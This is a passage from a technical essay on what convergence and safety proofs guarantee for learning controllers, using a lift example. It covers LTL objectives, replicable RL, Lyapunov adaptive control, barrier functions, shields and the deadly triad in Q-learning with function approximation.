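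Checking the estimated gap between actions after a run partly solves this problem. Suppose every estimate is within ε of the truth. If one action's estimate leads all the others by more than 2ε, that action is the best, because errors of at most ε on each side cannot reverse the order. With ε = 0.5, a lead of more than 1 is enough. A state where the true gap between the best action and the next best is above 2 will always show such a lead. If the true gap is between 1 and 2, the action with the highest estimate is the best one, but its lead may be too small to prove it. If the true gap is below 1, the action with the highest estimate may not be the best. An exact tie for best never passes this test, because no finite amount of data can distinguish it from a very small gap.

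This is the most useful guarantee the theorist can offer the lift's owner, because it covers the states where the choice matters most to the reward and doesn't require waiting for an unknown moment. However, the same estimates may be enough to guarantee the action in one state while guaranteeing nothing about the policy as a whole. If the gaps are smaller than 1, estimates accurate to 0.5 allow a loss of up to 1 in action value at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, these losses can total up to 100, the whole range of possible values.

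### Goals that rule out a finite-sample guarantee

An owner may prefer to give the controller a rule, such as "eventually answer every call" or "never open the doors between floors", instead of a reward. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for such rules, with operators like "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". The learner tries to maximise the probability that an endless run obeys the rule.

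Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that most rules written in linear temporal logic (LTL) have no finite-sample guarantee that covers every environment. The exceptions are rules for which a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run has kept or broken them, such as "answer this call within half an hour". "Eventually answer this call" doesn't qualify, because no finite delay breaks it. Neither does "never open the doors between floors", because no finite record can show that a run has kept it.

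Their example is a machine with two buttons, red and green. Each press of one button moves the machine to a goal with probability p, and each press of the other moves it to a trap with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The learner does not know which button leads to the goal. The best policy is to keep pressing that button, which eventually succeeds with probability 1. Pressing only the other button eventually leads to the trap with probability 1.

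Until the machine moves, the learner has no evidence about which button is which and can only guess. Its chance of seeing no movement in N presses is (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a billion, the learner has a 99.9% chance of seeing no movement in a million presses. To be right with 95% confidence, it needs about 2,300 presses if p is one in a thousand, and 2.3 billion if p is one in a billion. Because p could be even smaller, no number of presses is enough for every such machine. Yang and colleagues ran several published algorithms on this example and found that the data required rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

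Discounting rewards can make a guarantee about value easy to satisfy, but it does not help identify the best single action. Suppose the learner gets a reward of 1 at the goal, with a discount factor of 0.99. If p is one in a billion, the correct button has a value of about one ten-millionth and the wrong one has a value of zero. Either choice is then very close to optimal, but the learner still has no information about which button is correct. No finite number of samples can certify the best action in every possible environment. The guarantee of Chen and colleagues does not contradict this, because it can certify an action only where the gap is large enough.

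*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes an independent proof that "always" rules have no finite-sample guarantee, and extends the result to long-run average rewards. If "overall waiting time" for Matthias's lift means the undiscounted average over an endless future, then even the lift's average performance has no finite-sample guarantee unless somebody knows more about the building.

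The missing knowledge can be the smallest transition probability in the environment or the time the environment takes to settle into a steady pattern. Either is enough. A learner that knows p is at least one in a thousand can stop after 2,300 presses. But in a real building, the smallest probability may be that of an event nobody has seen yet, such as a rare sensor fault.

An asymptotic guarantee is still possible without such knowledge. In 2021 it was an open question whether any learner could converge for all rules in temporal logic. Palasamudram and colleagues credit a 2024 paper by Le and co-authors with the first method that does. Their own method learns to reach a target, using a decreasing guess for the smallest transition probability. At stage k it assumes that no transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ, and sets both the permitted error and the permitted chance of failure to 1/2ᵏ.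 The guess is eventually low enough for the assumption to be true. The permitted chances of failure have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages produce a wrong policy.

If the true p is one in a billion, the guess is too high until stage 30. At stage 29 the learner's stated confidence has no basis, and its data may not show this. Palasamudram and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm can never identify the stage after which all its policies are optimal. They describe the existence of such a stage as much stronger than ordinary convergence, but the two are equivalent for a learner that always chooses from a finite set of policies. The chosen policies then have only finitely many possible values, so their values can converge to the best one only by reaching it and staying there.

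### Asking for the same policy twice

Convergence implies that two identical lifts in identical buildings will eventually choose the same action wherever there is no tie. Since 2023, researchers have looked for learners that agree after a finite amount of data. Hopkins, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Generative to Episodic*, call a learner replicable if two runs in the same environment, using the same internal random numbers, produce exactly the same policy with probability at least 1 − ρ. The internal random numbers might determine the learner's starting policy, while the environment's randomness differs between the runs (*Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, 2025).

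With ρ = 0.1, a manufacturer could run the learner once, record its policy, and have 90% confidence that a second run would choose the same action in every state. The manufacturer could therefore predict single actions without knowing the action gap or the optimal policy. However, the prediction requires both runs to face the same probabilities, and a simulator never exactly matches a real building.

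Greedy choice can lead two runs to different actions, because a little noise can reverse the order of two nearly equal estimates. Hopkins and colleagues instead choose actions at random, giving higher odds to those with higher estimates. Slightly different estimates give slightly different odds, so two runs that share their random numbers usually make the same choice.

Getting separate training runs to agree can take many more samples than ordinary learning. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced the idea to the field, left open whether replicable learning is inherently harder. *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gave a lower bound on samples that grows with the cube of the problem's size, for learners that use no internal randomness. Hopkins and colleagues note that earlier lower bounds relied on an unproven conjecture, and they give the first proof that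 doesn't. They show that in tasks with a fixed, small number of steps, the samples a replicable learner needs grow at least as S², compared with S × A for ordinary learning.

Their own algorithm needs about S²A/(ρ²ε²) samples. For 500 states, two actions and ρ = 0.1, this is roughly 50,000 times as many as ordinary learning needs for the same accuracy, ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of steps. It is still a large improvement on the previous best method for a learner without a simulator, which needed a number of samples that grew as S⁷A⁷, or 10²¹ for a problem of this size. The new algorithm is also too slow to run in practice, and a faster version needs about 500 times as much data.

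Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) weaken the requirement in *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner must almost always produce a policy from a short list that depends only on the environment, but it doesn't need shared random numbers. To show why greedy learners fail this test, they use a chain of H steps, each with two almost equally good actions. Noise can decide the choice at each step separately, so a greedy learner could produce any of 2ᴴ policies, or about a billion for 30 steps.

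Their remedy is to put the actions in a fixed order and pick the first one whose estimate is within some tolerance of the highest. Suppose the first action in the order is truly 0.3 worse than the best action. The learner always picks it if the tolerance is 0.5 and never picks it if the tolerance is 0.1. Noise affects the choice only if the tolerance is very close to 0.3. The learner draws one tolerance at random for the whole problem, from a range wide enough that the tolerance is unlikely to fall close to any action's true gap from the best. Only the tolerance's position among those gaps matters, so a learner with a simulator has at most S × A × H + 1 likely policies.

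For 500 states, two actions and 30 steps, that is 30,001 policies out of 2¹⁵⁰⁰⁰. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, if the accuracy and reliability requirements are strict enough, any learner needs a list of at least 6,000 policies in some environments of this size. These lists are short compared with the number of possible policies, but they may not help predict a single action, because if a state has only two actions, a list of two policies can include both.

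The method also requires more data and lowers reward. In the version with a simulator, the permitted error in the estimates shrinks in proportion to the permitted chance of failure, so reducing that chance from 5% to 0.1% requires about 2,500 times as much data. The learner also accepts actions slightly worse than the best it has found. Zhang and colleagues added the tolerance rule to three standard learning algorithms, each on a different simple control task, and ran every setting 25 times. Larger tolerances made the results more consistent but lowered the average reward. The tests measured how much the rewards varied between runs, and two runs with the same reward may still have chosen different actions.

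## The case for guarantees that hold at every moment

A proof about the finished policy gives little assurance to someone who rides a lift while its controller is still learning. Control engineers therefore try to prove a limit on how far the running system can stray from its intended behaviour, starting from the first second. They accept in exchange that the controller may never find the best policy, or even learn the machine's true properties. Vernade and colleagues call optimality "often a luxury" in this field, where stability and safety come first.

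### Following a reference model

Model-reference adaptive control is the classic design in which a controller adjusts its own parameters to make a machine behave like a reference model. The proof relies on a "matching" assumption that some ideal setting of the parameters would make the machine behave exactly like the model. The engineer chooses a Lyapunov function that adds the squared tracking error to the squared error in the parameters, then derives an update rule under which this sum cannot grow. The ideal parameters appear in the derivation but cancel out of the rule, so the controller can apply it without their values.

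Vernade and colleagues simulated a machine whose damping coefficient suddenly falls from 10 to 0.1. The controller's parameters change rapidly at that moment, and the output keeps following its target.

### One unknown number

The argument is easiest to follow with a single unknown. Let x be a deviation that the controller should bring to zero, and let it change at the rate

x′ = θx + u

where u is the controller's action and θ is a fixed number that the controller does not know. If θ is 5 and the controller does nothing, x grows about 148-fold every second. If the controller knew θ, it could apply u = −(θ + 1)x, which gives x′ = −x and a smooth decay. The adaptive controller uses an estimate k instead, and raises it for as long as x differs from zero:

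u = −(k + 1)x

k′ = g x²

The number g, called the adaptation gain, sets how fast the estimate moves. The Lyapunov function is

V = x²/2 + (θ − k)²/(2g)

The first term of V changes at the rate xx′ = (θ − k − 1)x², and the second at the rate −(θ − k)k′/g = −(θ − k)x². These add up to −x², so V never increases, whatever θ is.

Suppose θ = 5, the estimate starts at 0, x starts at 1 and g = 1. Then V starts at 0.5 + 12.5 = 13. Neither term of V can be negative, so from the first instant x²/2 can never exceed 13 and x can never exceed √26, or about 5.10.

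Dividing the rate of change of x by that of k and integrating gives the exact path, x² = 1 + 8k − k². The estimate k is too low at first, so x rises, peaking at 4.12 after half a second, when k passes 4. Then x decays to zero and is below 0.01 after 2.1 seconds. The estimate ends at 8.12 instead of the true value, 5. Any k above 4 makes x shrink, and k can only rise, so the rule never brings k back to 5.

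Lecture notes from the University of Illinois use the same example with g = 1. They describe the method more as a search through controller gains until one works than as an attempt to estimate θ, and they warn of "possibly poor transient behavior".

The action in a given state depends on this history. When x = 1 at the start, the controller applies u = −1, but if a disturbance returns x to 1 after the system has settled, it applies u = −9.12. An engineer with a complete record of x could work out either action afterwards, because the estimate is g times the accumulated total of x². Predicting the second action would require knowing θ.

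Faster adaptation makes the transient smaller:

| Adaptation gain g | Highest x | Proved limit on x | Final estimate | Longest delay the final gain tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.12 | 5.10 | 8.1 | 0.130 s |
| 10 | 1.61 | 1.87 | 9.1 | 0.120 s |
| 100 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 14.8 | 0.083 s |

The last column shows one drawback. The controller's final action is −(k + 1) times x, so a higher estimate means a stronger reaction to every deviation. A strong reaction that arrives late pushes the system the wrong way. A delay of a tenth of a second between measuring and acting would make the system unstable if the controller kept its final gain from the bottom row, but not if it kept the gain from the top row. Noise is also a problem, because a disturbance that never stops would keep raising the estimate.

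### What the limit depends on

The figure of 5.10 depends on the unknown θ, because the limit on x is the square root of x₀² + (θ − k₀)²/g, where x₀ and k₀ are the starting values. The proof guarantees that a limit exists for every θ, but an engineer needs some knowledge of θ to calculate it. For example, an engineer who knows that θ lies between 0 and 10 can guarantee that x will stay below 10.05 with g = 1, or below 1.42 with g = 100.

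That engineer might not need a learning controller, though, because the fixed rule u = −11x makes x shrink from the start for every θ up to 10. The argument for adapting is that a gain of 11 may be far stronger than necessary. With θ = 0 and g = 1, the adaptive controller's gain settles at only 1.41. With θ = 10, x first climbs to 9.06 and the gain settles at 19.1, which is higher than the fixed rule's 11.

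The Lyapunov argument also limits the total of x² over all time to 13, because V starts at 13, falls at the rate x² and cannot go below zero. A finite total does not by itself show that x goes to zero. *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a curve with endless spikes, all of height 1 but ever narrower, whose total area is only about 2.72. Proofs in adaptive control exclude such curves with Barbalat's lemma, which requires that the curve cannot become arbitrarily steep. Here the speed of x has a limit, so a spike of height 1 needs a minimum width, and only finitely many can fit within the total of 13.

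The lemma does not give a time by which x must become small. An engineer can conclude from the finite total that x spends at most 1,300 seconds above 0.1, though it spends only 1.6 seconds there. A finite total of squares also allows very slow decay, such as x = 1/(t + 1), which takes 999 seconds to fall to a thousandth. Boveiri, Mohajerin Esfahani and Khosravi (2025), in *Accelerating Adaptive Systems via Normalized Parameter Estimation Laws*, attribute slow convergence to the update rule, because adaptation almost stops when the state is close to zero. They add a term that keeps it going there, and prove that totals of smaller powers of |x| are finite too. A finite total of |x|, for example, rules out x = 1/(t + 1). The state settled faster in their simulations, but their proof still does not give a time by which it must settle.

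### Persistent excitation

To learn θ itself, the controller needs data that stay informative, a condition called persistent excitation. With one unknown number, this means that for some window length T and some α above zero, the total of x² over every window of length T is at least α, however late the window begins. For several unknowns, Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues (2015), in *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability*, require every weighted combination of the signals, with the weights scaled to a fixed size, to pass the same test. Two signals that are always equal fail it, because the data determine only the sum of their parameters. *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (2021) explains geometrically that the parameter error can stay at right angles to the signals, where it has no effect on the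 control and the controller never corrects it.

The worked case fails the test because x goes to zero, so late windows contain almost no signal, and good control thus removes the evidence needed for learning. Vernade and colleagues compare this to the conflict in reinforcement learning between exploring and exploiting existing knowledge. Watkins and Dayan's theorem requires endless exploration because it guarantees convergence to the true action values, but many adaptive controllers guarantee only that the tracking error will vanish, so they don't need such exploration. Engineers can force excitation by adding noise to the reference signal, but Boveiri and colleagues note that this makes the transient worse.

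Even a rich reference signal does not guarantee a fixed speed of learning. Jenkins and colleagues proved that standard adaptive systems have an unbounded region of starting errors in which the errors shrink arbitrarily slowly, and complained that the literature had often claimed otherwise. The worked case shows why if we change its target from 0 to 1. A controller whose gain starts far too high holds x close to 0 even though the target is 1, so it gets very little data to correct the gain. With g = 1, halving an excess gain of 10 takes about 50 seconds, but halving an excess gain of 100 takes more than an hour. The data satisfy the definition in each run, but α depends on the starting error, so an engineer who cannot limit that error cannot say in advance how fast the controller will learn.

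### Attempts to guarantee the transient

Hovakimyan and colleagues wanted engineers to be able to calculate limits on the transient before a flight. Earlier designers had found that fast adaptation put high frequencies into the control signal and made aircraft more sensitive to delays. L1 adaptive control, named after a measure of how much a system can magnify the peak of its input, is designed to adapt quickly without these effects. A predictor simulates the machine using the current estimate, and the controller updates that estimate using the difference between the prediction and the measurement. A filter then removes fast changes from the control signal, so the estimate can change quickly without making the actuators move quickly.

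If θ and its first estimate lie between −θmax and θmax, the prediction error never exceeds 2θmax/√g. With θmax = 10 and g = 10,000, that is 0.2. But the machine's state and the predictor's could both grow without limit while staying within 0.2 of each other, so the method needs a further condition on the filter. The University of Illinois' *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control* claims that the complete method gives limits an engineer can predict, for the transient as well as the settled state, without retuning. Gregory, Valavani and co-authors reported that the method kept a small unmanned aircraft stable and predictable in flight tests.

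Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control*, argued that the learning contributes nothing to this. Their reasoning works on the plant above. With a simple filter, the control signal changes at the rate

u′ = −c(u + (k + 1)x)

where c is the filter's speed. If the estimate were exactly right, u + (k + 1)x would equal x′ + x, by the plant's own equation. The rule would then be u′ = −c(x′ + x), which makes u equal to −c times x minus c times the accumulated total of x, apart from a constant. This is a proportional-integral controller, one of the oldest designs in engineering, and θ does not appear in it. A wrong estimate only adds a disturbance, which dies away if the system stays bounded. If the proportional-integral controller cannot stabilise the machine, the L1 controller cannot either. With θ = 5, both need c to be above 5.

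Ortega and Panteley added that the limit on the prediction error holds only if the predictor starts in exactly the machine's state. The successful applications did not surprise them, because proportional-integral control is known to be robust. In *L1-Adaptive Control* (2014), Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues concluded that the filter made performance worse than in ordinary model-reference control. Hovakimyan's group at the University of Illinois called the critics' claims wrong and published rebuttals. But Ortega and Panteley pointed out that a paper Hovakimyan co-wrote had already described L1 controllers as approximating "an implementable non-adaptive linear controller".

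The algebra is convincing for the simple linear machines it covers. It suggests that the L1 controller is predictable because of its filter and the prior limits on θ, and partly because what it learns has little lasting influence on what it does. This does not mean the controller is unsafe.

### Constraining a reinforcement learner

Standard reinforcement learning has no counterpart to V. Vernade and colleagues note that actor-critic methods, a widely used family that trains one network to act and another to judge its actions, aim for the best final policy and do not ensure good behaviour during learning. Designers can include safety in the reward, but the learner may still act unsafely during training. More fundamentally, a robot that learns without a model cannot avoid a destructive action until it has tried that action or a similar one, as Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) point out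 in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*. Any guarantee that holds from the first moment therefore needs knowledge from outside the learner.

Vernade and colleagues put an adaptive controller underneath a learned policy. They trained a policy to make a simulated robot run, froze it, and later halved the damping in the robot's joints. The frozen policy's performance dropped drastically, but with the adaptive controller correcting the joints, the robot ran well again. They had to alter the controller's update rule to handle the robot's contact with the ground, and the original rule's proof does not cover the altered one.

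Other methods restrict what the learner may do. One uses a Lyapunov function to give each state a budget for future harm. The engineer calculates these budgets from a baseline policy known to be acceptable. The learner may then change its policy only if, in every state, the expected immediate harm plus the expected budget of the next state stays within the current budget. In a state with a budget of 2, for example, an action that causes 0.5 units of harm must lead to states whose budgets average at most 1.5. Adding up the steps shows that the expected total harm never exceeds the starting budget.

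Gu and colleagues object that suitable Lyapunov functions can be hard to design and that a baseline policy may not be available. Another problem, for a single passenger, is that the limit applies to expected harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 400 units of harm uses only 0.4 units of the budget, so the constraint can hold at every step and still permit a rare disaster.

Cheng (2021), in *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems*, derived limits on the state itself by blending the learned policy with a controller designed by engineers. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, giving more weight to the designed controller guaranteed that the system stayed closer to balance throughout training. Too much weight can prevent the system from learning the best policy. Without the designed controller, learning on the same task can be erratic. In one of six training runs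 that differed only in their random numbers, the learner failed to improve.

### Barrier functions

A control barrier function is used to keep a system inside a safe set, whereas a Lyapunov function for stability is used to drive it towards a target. The barrier function measures the margin left before the edge of the set. This margin may shrink no faster than at a rate proportional to its size, so the permitted speed towards the edge falls to zero as the margin runs out.

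In the earlier plant, suppose θ is now known to be 5 and x must stay between −3 and 3. At x = 1 there are 2 units of room above, so with a proportion of 1 per second, x may rise by at most 2 per second, and u must be at most −3. There are 4 units of room below, so x may fall by at most 4 per second, and u must be at least −9. A filter between the learner and the motor therefore passes any action from −9 to −3 unchanged. If the learner proposes 0, the filter substitutes −3, the nearest permitted action.

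From x = 1, the system cannot reach 2.9 in less than three seconds, and it never passes 3. But within the permitted range, the learner can hold x still or move it towards either limit. An observer who knows the barrier but not the policy can rule out some actions but cannot tell which of the others to expect. In Cheng's simulations of a pendulum, the barrier permitted both the first policy in training, which took the pendulum to the edge of the safe region and left it there, and the last, which quickly brought it upright. In another simulation, where a car had to keep its distance from others, a learner without a barrier caused collisions throughout training.

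The engineer has to know the machine fairly well. If θ might be anywhere from 4 to 6, the permitted range at x = 1 shrinks to between −8 and −4. If θ might be anywhere from 0 to 10, no action satisfies both conditions, and the engineer would have to allow faster movement towards the limits and fit a stronger motor. The adaptive controller works for any θ, but how far x strays depends on θ, so both methods need prior knowledge to give a numerical bound on x.

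Engineers can use data to narrow the uncertainty, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate the statistics are. Cheng found that widely used models of uncertainty can be highly inaccurate about rare events. In records of highway driving, the smallest failure probability that could be estimated accurately with a model depended closely on the amount of data available. A barrier built on such a model might fail far more often than predicted.

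### Backup controllers

Another arrangement leaves the learner in control until the last moment when a simpler, verified controller could still return the system to safety. The engineer needs the verified controller, the set of states from which it can recover, and a limit on how far the system can move between checks.

Suppose the motor in the same plant cannot push harder than 20 in either direction. With θ = 5, full reverse gives x′ = 5x − 20, which can bring x down only if x is below 4. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup before x reaches 4. A monitor that checks only the state must allow for the learner pushing at full power in the wrong direction until the next check. With a check every hundredth of a second, it can wait until x reaches 3.61. If slow hardware allows a check only every tenth of a second, it must switch at 0.85, which leaves the learner in control of only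 a small part of the range.

Each check guarantees that a rescue will still be possible at the next check. It does not determine what the learner does in between or when the backup will take over. Once the backup is in control, its actions are predictable, provided the engineer's model is correct.

### Shields

A shield checks each proposed action against a model of the system and replaces unsafe ones. Gu and colleagues distinguish three ways of enforcing such limits. Action masking removes the unsafe options before the learner chooses. Action replacement substitutes a safe action afterwards, and action projection substitutes the safe action closest to the one proposed, as the barrier filter did. All three need a model that correctly identifies unsafe actions. In one system that Gu and colleagues describe, a checker compares the model with what happens and permits unsafe actions if the model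 is wrong.

Crites and Barto's lift already had a simple mask, since no car could pass a floor where one of its riders wanted to get off. A similar rule could prevent Matthias's half-hour wait. In the worst case in their building, a car has just left the waiting passenger's floor carrying riders to all nine other floors. At 1.45 seconds per floor and about 7 seconds per stop, dropping them off takes about 76 seconds, and returning without stopping takes about 20 more. A shield could start a timer at each call and, after 28 minutes, reserve one car to drop off its riders, take on nobody else and go straight to the waiting passenger. The car would arrive about 24 seconds before the wait reached half an hour.

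To apply the rule, the shield's designer must know the car's speed and the length of a stop, but not the policy, the reward or whether the learner has converged. Yang and colleagues' limit on learning "always" rules from data does not apply, because the designer supplies the knowledge that their learner lacked. The assumptions can still fail, for example if a rider holds the doors open for half a minute or if more calls become overdue at once than there are cars to reserve, so a real design would start earlier.

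The Q-learning theorem can still apply if the shield always permits the same actions in a given state, with the timers counted as part of the state. The learner then converges to the best policy the shield allows. But the shield leaves the choice to the learner for the first 28 minutes. The executive on the 34th floor would know that a car must come within the half hour, but would not know which car, or whether the wait will be 20 seconds or 20 minutes.

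## Whether real learning controllers meet the conditions of the proofs

A convergence theorem gives a lift's owner information only if the lift's controller meets the theorem's conditions. A controller that doesn't meet them may still work well, as Crites and Barto's did, but the evidence for that comes from testing, not the theorem.

### The conditions, one by one

The designer can guarantee some of the conditions, such as bounded rewards, a discount factor below 1 and suitable step sizes. The others depend on the machine and its surroundings.

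The theorem requires a finite table. Crites and Barto's lift has 3 × 10²² states, which is finite but far too many to store. A robot's joint angles vary continuously, so they must be divided into ranges to fit in a table. The simulated running robot that Vernade and colleagues used has six joints, and dividing each joint's angle and speed into only ten ranges would give 10¹² states. Rounding also causes a new problem. Two positions within the same range can lead to different results, so the chances of each next state depend on more than the recorded state.

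The proofs also assume that the environment's behaviour stays the same. In practice, a robot's joints wear, a vehicle meets rain and roadworks, and a building's traffic changes when a tenant moves in. A designer could make the description accurate again by including the date in the state, but each date occurs only once, and the theorem requires infinitely many visits to every state.

Crites and Barto's lift system also broke two conditions of the proofs, because it lacked full observation and had more than one learner. A vehicle breaks the first if its sensors cannot detect a child behind a parked van, and the second if it shares the road with other vehicles that are learning.

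A lift controller can repeat its trials indefinitely, but a vehicle can't repeatedly drive off a bridge to learn the value of that action. If a simulator supplies those trials, the table converges to the action values for the simulator, which may differ from those for the real vehicle.

### How shared estimates break the contraction

Nearly all practical learners replace the table with function approximation. In the linear form, which is the simplest, the designer describes each state and action by a few numbers called features, and the learner estimates the action value as a weighted sum of them. Changing one weight changes many estimates, so the learner can estimate values for states it has never visited.

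A small example, similar to but simpler than one Baird published in 1995, shows how this can go wrong. State A always leads to state B, and B always leads back to itself. There is only one action and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The feature is 1 in A and 2 in B, so a single weight w gives estimates of w and 2w. Setting w = 0 makes both estimates correct.

Suppose w starts at 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The estimates are 1 and 2, and the exact update changes both to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The largest error falls from 2 to 1.8, as the contraction argument requires. But the learner cannot store 1.8 for both, because its estimate for B is always twice its estimate for A. If both squared errors count equally, the closest fit is w = 1.08, which gives estimates of 1.08 and 2.16, so the largest error grows from 2 to 2.16. Each further round multiplies w by 1.08, and after 100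 rounds it is about 2,200.

Q-learning from single samples has the same problem. With a step size of 0.1, each visit to A raises w by 8% and each visit to B lowers it by 4%, so w grows without limit if the learner visits both equally often. Shrinking step sizes slow the growth but don't stop it, because their sum is infinite.

A learner that followed the system would visit A once and then stay in B, and w would shrink to zero. The divergence requires the combination of shared estimates, updates that rely on other estimates, and a data mix that differs from what the learner's policy would produce. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad, and Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, treats it as the theory's central challenge.

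Convergence can also depend on which version of an algorithm the engineer uses. Lee and Lim (2026), in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, compare repeated fitting, as in the first calculation above, with gradual updates. In one of their examples, repeated fitting multiplies the weight by about −4 in every round, while gradual updates with a step size of 0.1 reach the right answer in a single step. In another example, with only one state, repeated fitting converges but gradual updates with a step size of 0.5 multiply the weight by −4. With a step size of 0.01, they would converge too. A convergence proof for one method therefore does not carry over to the other, even though both have the same resting points.

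### Policies that keep switching

A learner's estimates can stay small while its policy never settles. Suppose a lift car can stop for a waiting passenger or pass, and that only the immediate reward counts. Passing is always worth 0. Stopping is worth 1 if the lifts are on schedule and −1 if they are running late. The features do not distinguish these two situations, so the learner has a single estimate for stopping. If the cars nearly always stop, they are running late for 80% of decisions, so stopping is worth −0.6 on average and the learner switches to passing. Once they nearly always pass, they are late for 20% of decisions, so stopping is worth 0.6 on average and the learner switches back.

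While the estimate for stopping is positive, the greedy policy is to stop. The lifts then run late, and stopping earns an average of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the estimate falls below zero. The greedy policy is then to pass, so the lifts catch up, the occasional exploratory stop earns an average of 0.6, and the estimate rises again. With shrinking step sizes, the estimate converges to 0, but the greedy action keeps switching forever. The best policy is to stop when on schedule and pass when late, but this learner's features can't represent it.

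A policy whose probability of stopping rises gradually with the estimate can avoid the switching. If the share of late decisions rises in proportion to the probability of stopping, the learner settles at an estimate of 0 and stops half the time. Its policy has converged, but an observer predicting its next action will be right only half the time.

### What is now proved about Q-learning without a table

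In 2024 Meyn proved that the weights in linear Q-learning stay bounded, with probability 1, if the learner collects its data using a suitable policy. Researchers had long believed that the weights could grow without limit. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) added a rate by showing that, after some finite time, the average squared size of the weights is at most a constant plus a term that fades to zero.

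The policy in both results is close to greedy but smooth, with a small fixed share of random actions. It becomes less sensitive to the estimates as the weights grow, so large weights don't cause abrupt changes in behaviour. The example with states A and B doesn't contradict these results, because its data came equally from both states regardless of the learner's policy.

Liu and colleagues prove that a table converges to the true action values under a similar policy. For the linear learner, they prove only that the weights converge to a bounded region, within which they may keep moving. The region is centred on zero, so reversing the sign of every weight gives another point in it, with the order of the actions reversed in every state. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change the order of the actions, so the region contains weights for every greedy policy that the features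 can express. The lift's owner therefore can't predict from boundedness alone which action the controller will choose.

Other proofs reach stronger conclusions by changing the algorithm or adding assumptions. Liu and colleagues describe several common changes:

- A target network is a slowly updated copy of the weights, which the learner uses to calculate its targets.
- A replay buffer stores past experience for the learner to sample again.
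- Projection forces the weights back into a fixed region after each update.
- Regularisation penalises large weights.

None of these methods works for every problem. A target network gives the learner time to fit each set of targets before they change, but in the example with A and B, that procedure multiplies w by 1.08. A strong enough penalty would bring w to zero there, but in other problems it would pull estimates towards zero even if the true values were large. *Regularized Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2024) gives a finite-time bound for one regularised method, but the bound includes an approximation error that generally cannot be removed.

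Lee and Lim offer a test for convergence. Each greedy policy corresponds to a matrix that multiplies the learner's error at each update, and the learner switches between these matrices as its estimates change. The joint spectral radius is the error's highest long-run growth rate per step under any sequence of switches. If it is below 1, the average update has exactly one resting point and approaches it exponentially fast. The example with A and B has only one policy, and with a step size of 0.1 the growth rate is 1.02, so the test correctly does not certify convergence. The test can also fail for a learner that would converge, because the joint spectral radius covers sequences of switches that the learner might never make.

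A lift's owner would have trouble using this test because the matrices depend on the building's transition probabilities. Passing it would not guarantee an optimal policy either. The point where learning settles is a compromise between the true update and what the features can represent, so the best action in a state may still have a lower estimate than another action.

Much less is known about deep networks, in which the estimates are not a weighted sum of fixed features. Liu and colleagues list four analyses of Q-learning with neural networks. Two assume that the data come from a behaviour policy already close to optimal. Another assumes independent samples from a fixed distribution, a condition that data from a running lift do not meet. The fourth covers a learner that follows its own mostly greedy policy, but only if it uses a target network and a replay buffer.

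In March 2026 Rawat found that reinforcement learning still had no global convergence guarantees outside tabular settings. He warned that these methods can settle on a poor policy without any sign of it, and that small implementation details can determine whether a learner converges or diverges. An engineer who cites the 1992 theorem to support a deep network is therefore relying on a result about a different algorithm.

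### Rohrs's counterexample

Proofs in adaptive control do not require a lookup table, but they have other conditions. *Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook, describes an "ideal case" in which the engineer knows the delay before a control action takes effect, upper limits on the complexity of the machine's model, and the direction in which the action first moves the output.

At the end of the 1970s, control theorists proved that several adaptive controllers were stable from any starting point. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues pointed out in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985) that these proofs all assumed knowledge of the machine's relative degree, which measures how directly a control action affects the output. In the plant x′ = θx + u from the worked case, the action u changes the speed of x at once. A real motor needs time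 to build up force, so its effect is less direct. Engineers have to leave such details out of their models because every machine has some fast behaviour that nobody can model accurately.

Rohrs and colleagues simulated a simple machine with a fast response that the model left out. This response died away about fifteen times as quickly as the part the model included. They found two ways for the controller to become unstable.

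The first instability depends on frequency. At about 2.6 cycles per second, the machine's response lagged half a cycle behind the control signal, so a correction at that frequency pushed the wrong way. When the reference signal contained an oscillation at this frequency, the output and the controller's parameters grew until the system became unstable within 20 seconds. A slightly larger oscillation at half the frequency caused no instability.

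The second is slower and can happen with a disturbance of any frequency, including a constant one. The output appeared to settle with a small remaining error, but that error kept moving one of the parameters until, after several minutes, it reached a value that made the system unstable. A smaller disturbance only delayed this, and the delay was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's size.

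The worked case shows why. Suppose θ = 5, the adaptation gain is 1 and the estimate k has settled at 8.12, as before. Add a motor with the same fast lag as in the simulations, and a constant push of 1. The push holds x slightly away from zero, at 1/(k − 4), or about 0.24. If k were fixed, x would stay there indefinitely, but the adaptive rule raises k at the rate x², so k keeps climbing. Any k above 4 would be stable without the lag, but with it the system becomes unstable once k passes 12.6, which takes about 190 seconds. A push of 0.1 has the same effect after about five hours.

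The lag also undermines the claim that the controller works for every θ. If θ is above about 7.6, no fixed value of k makes the system stable.

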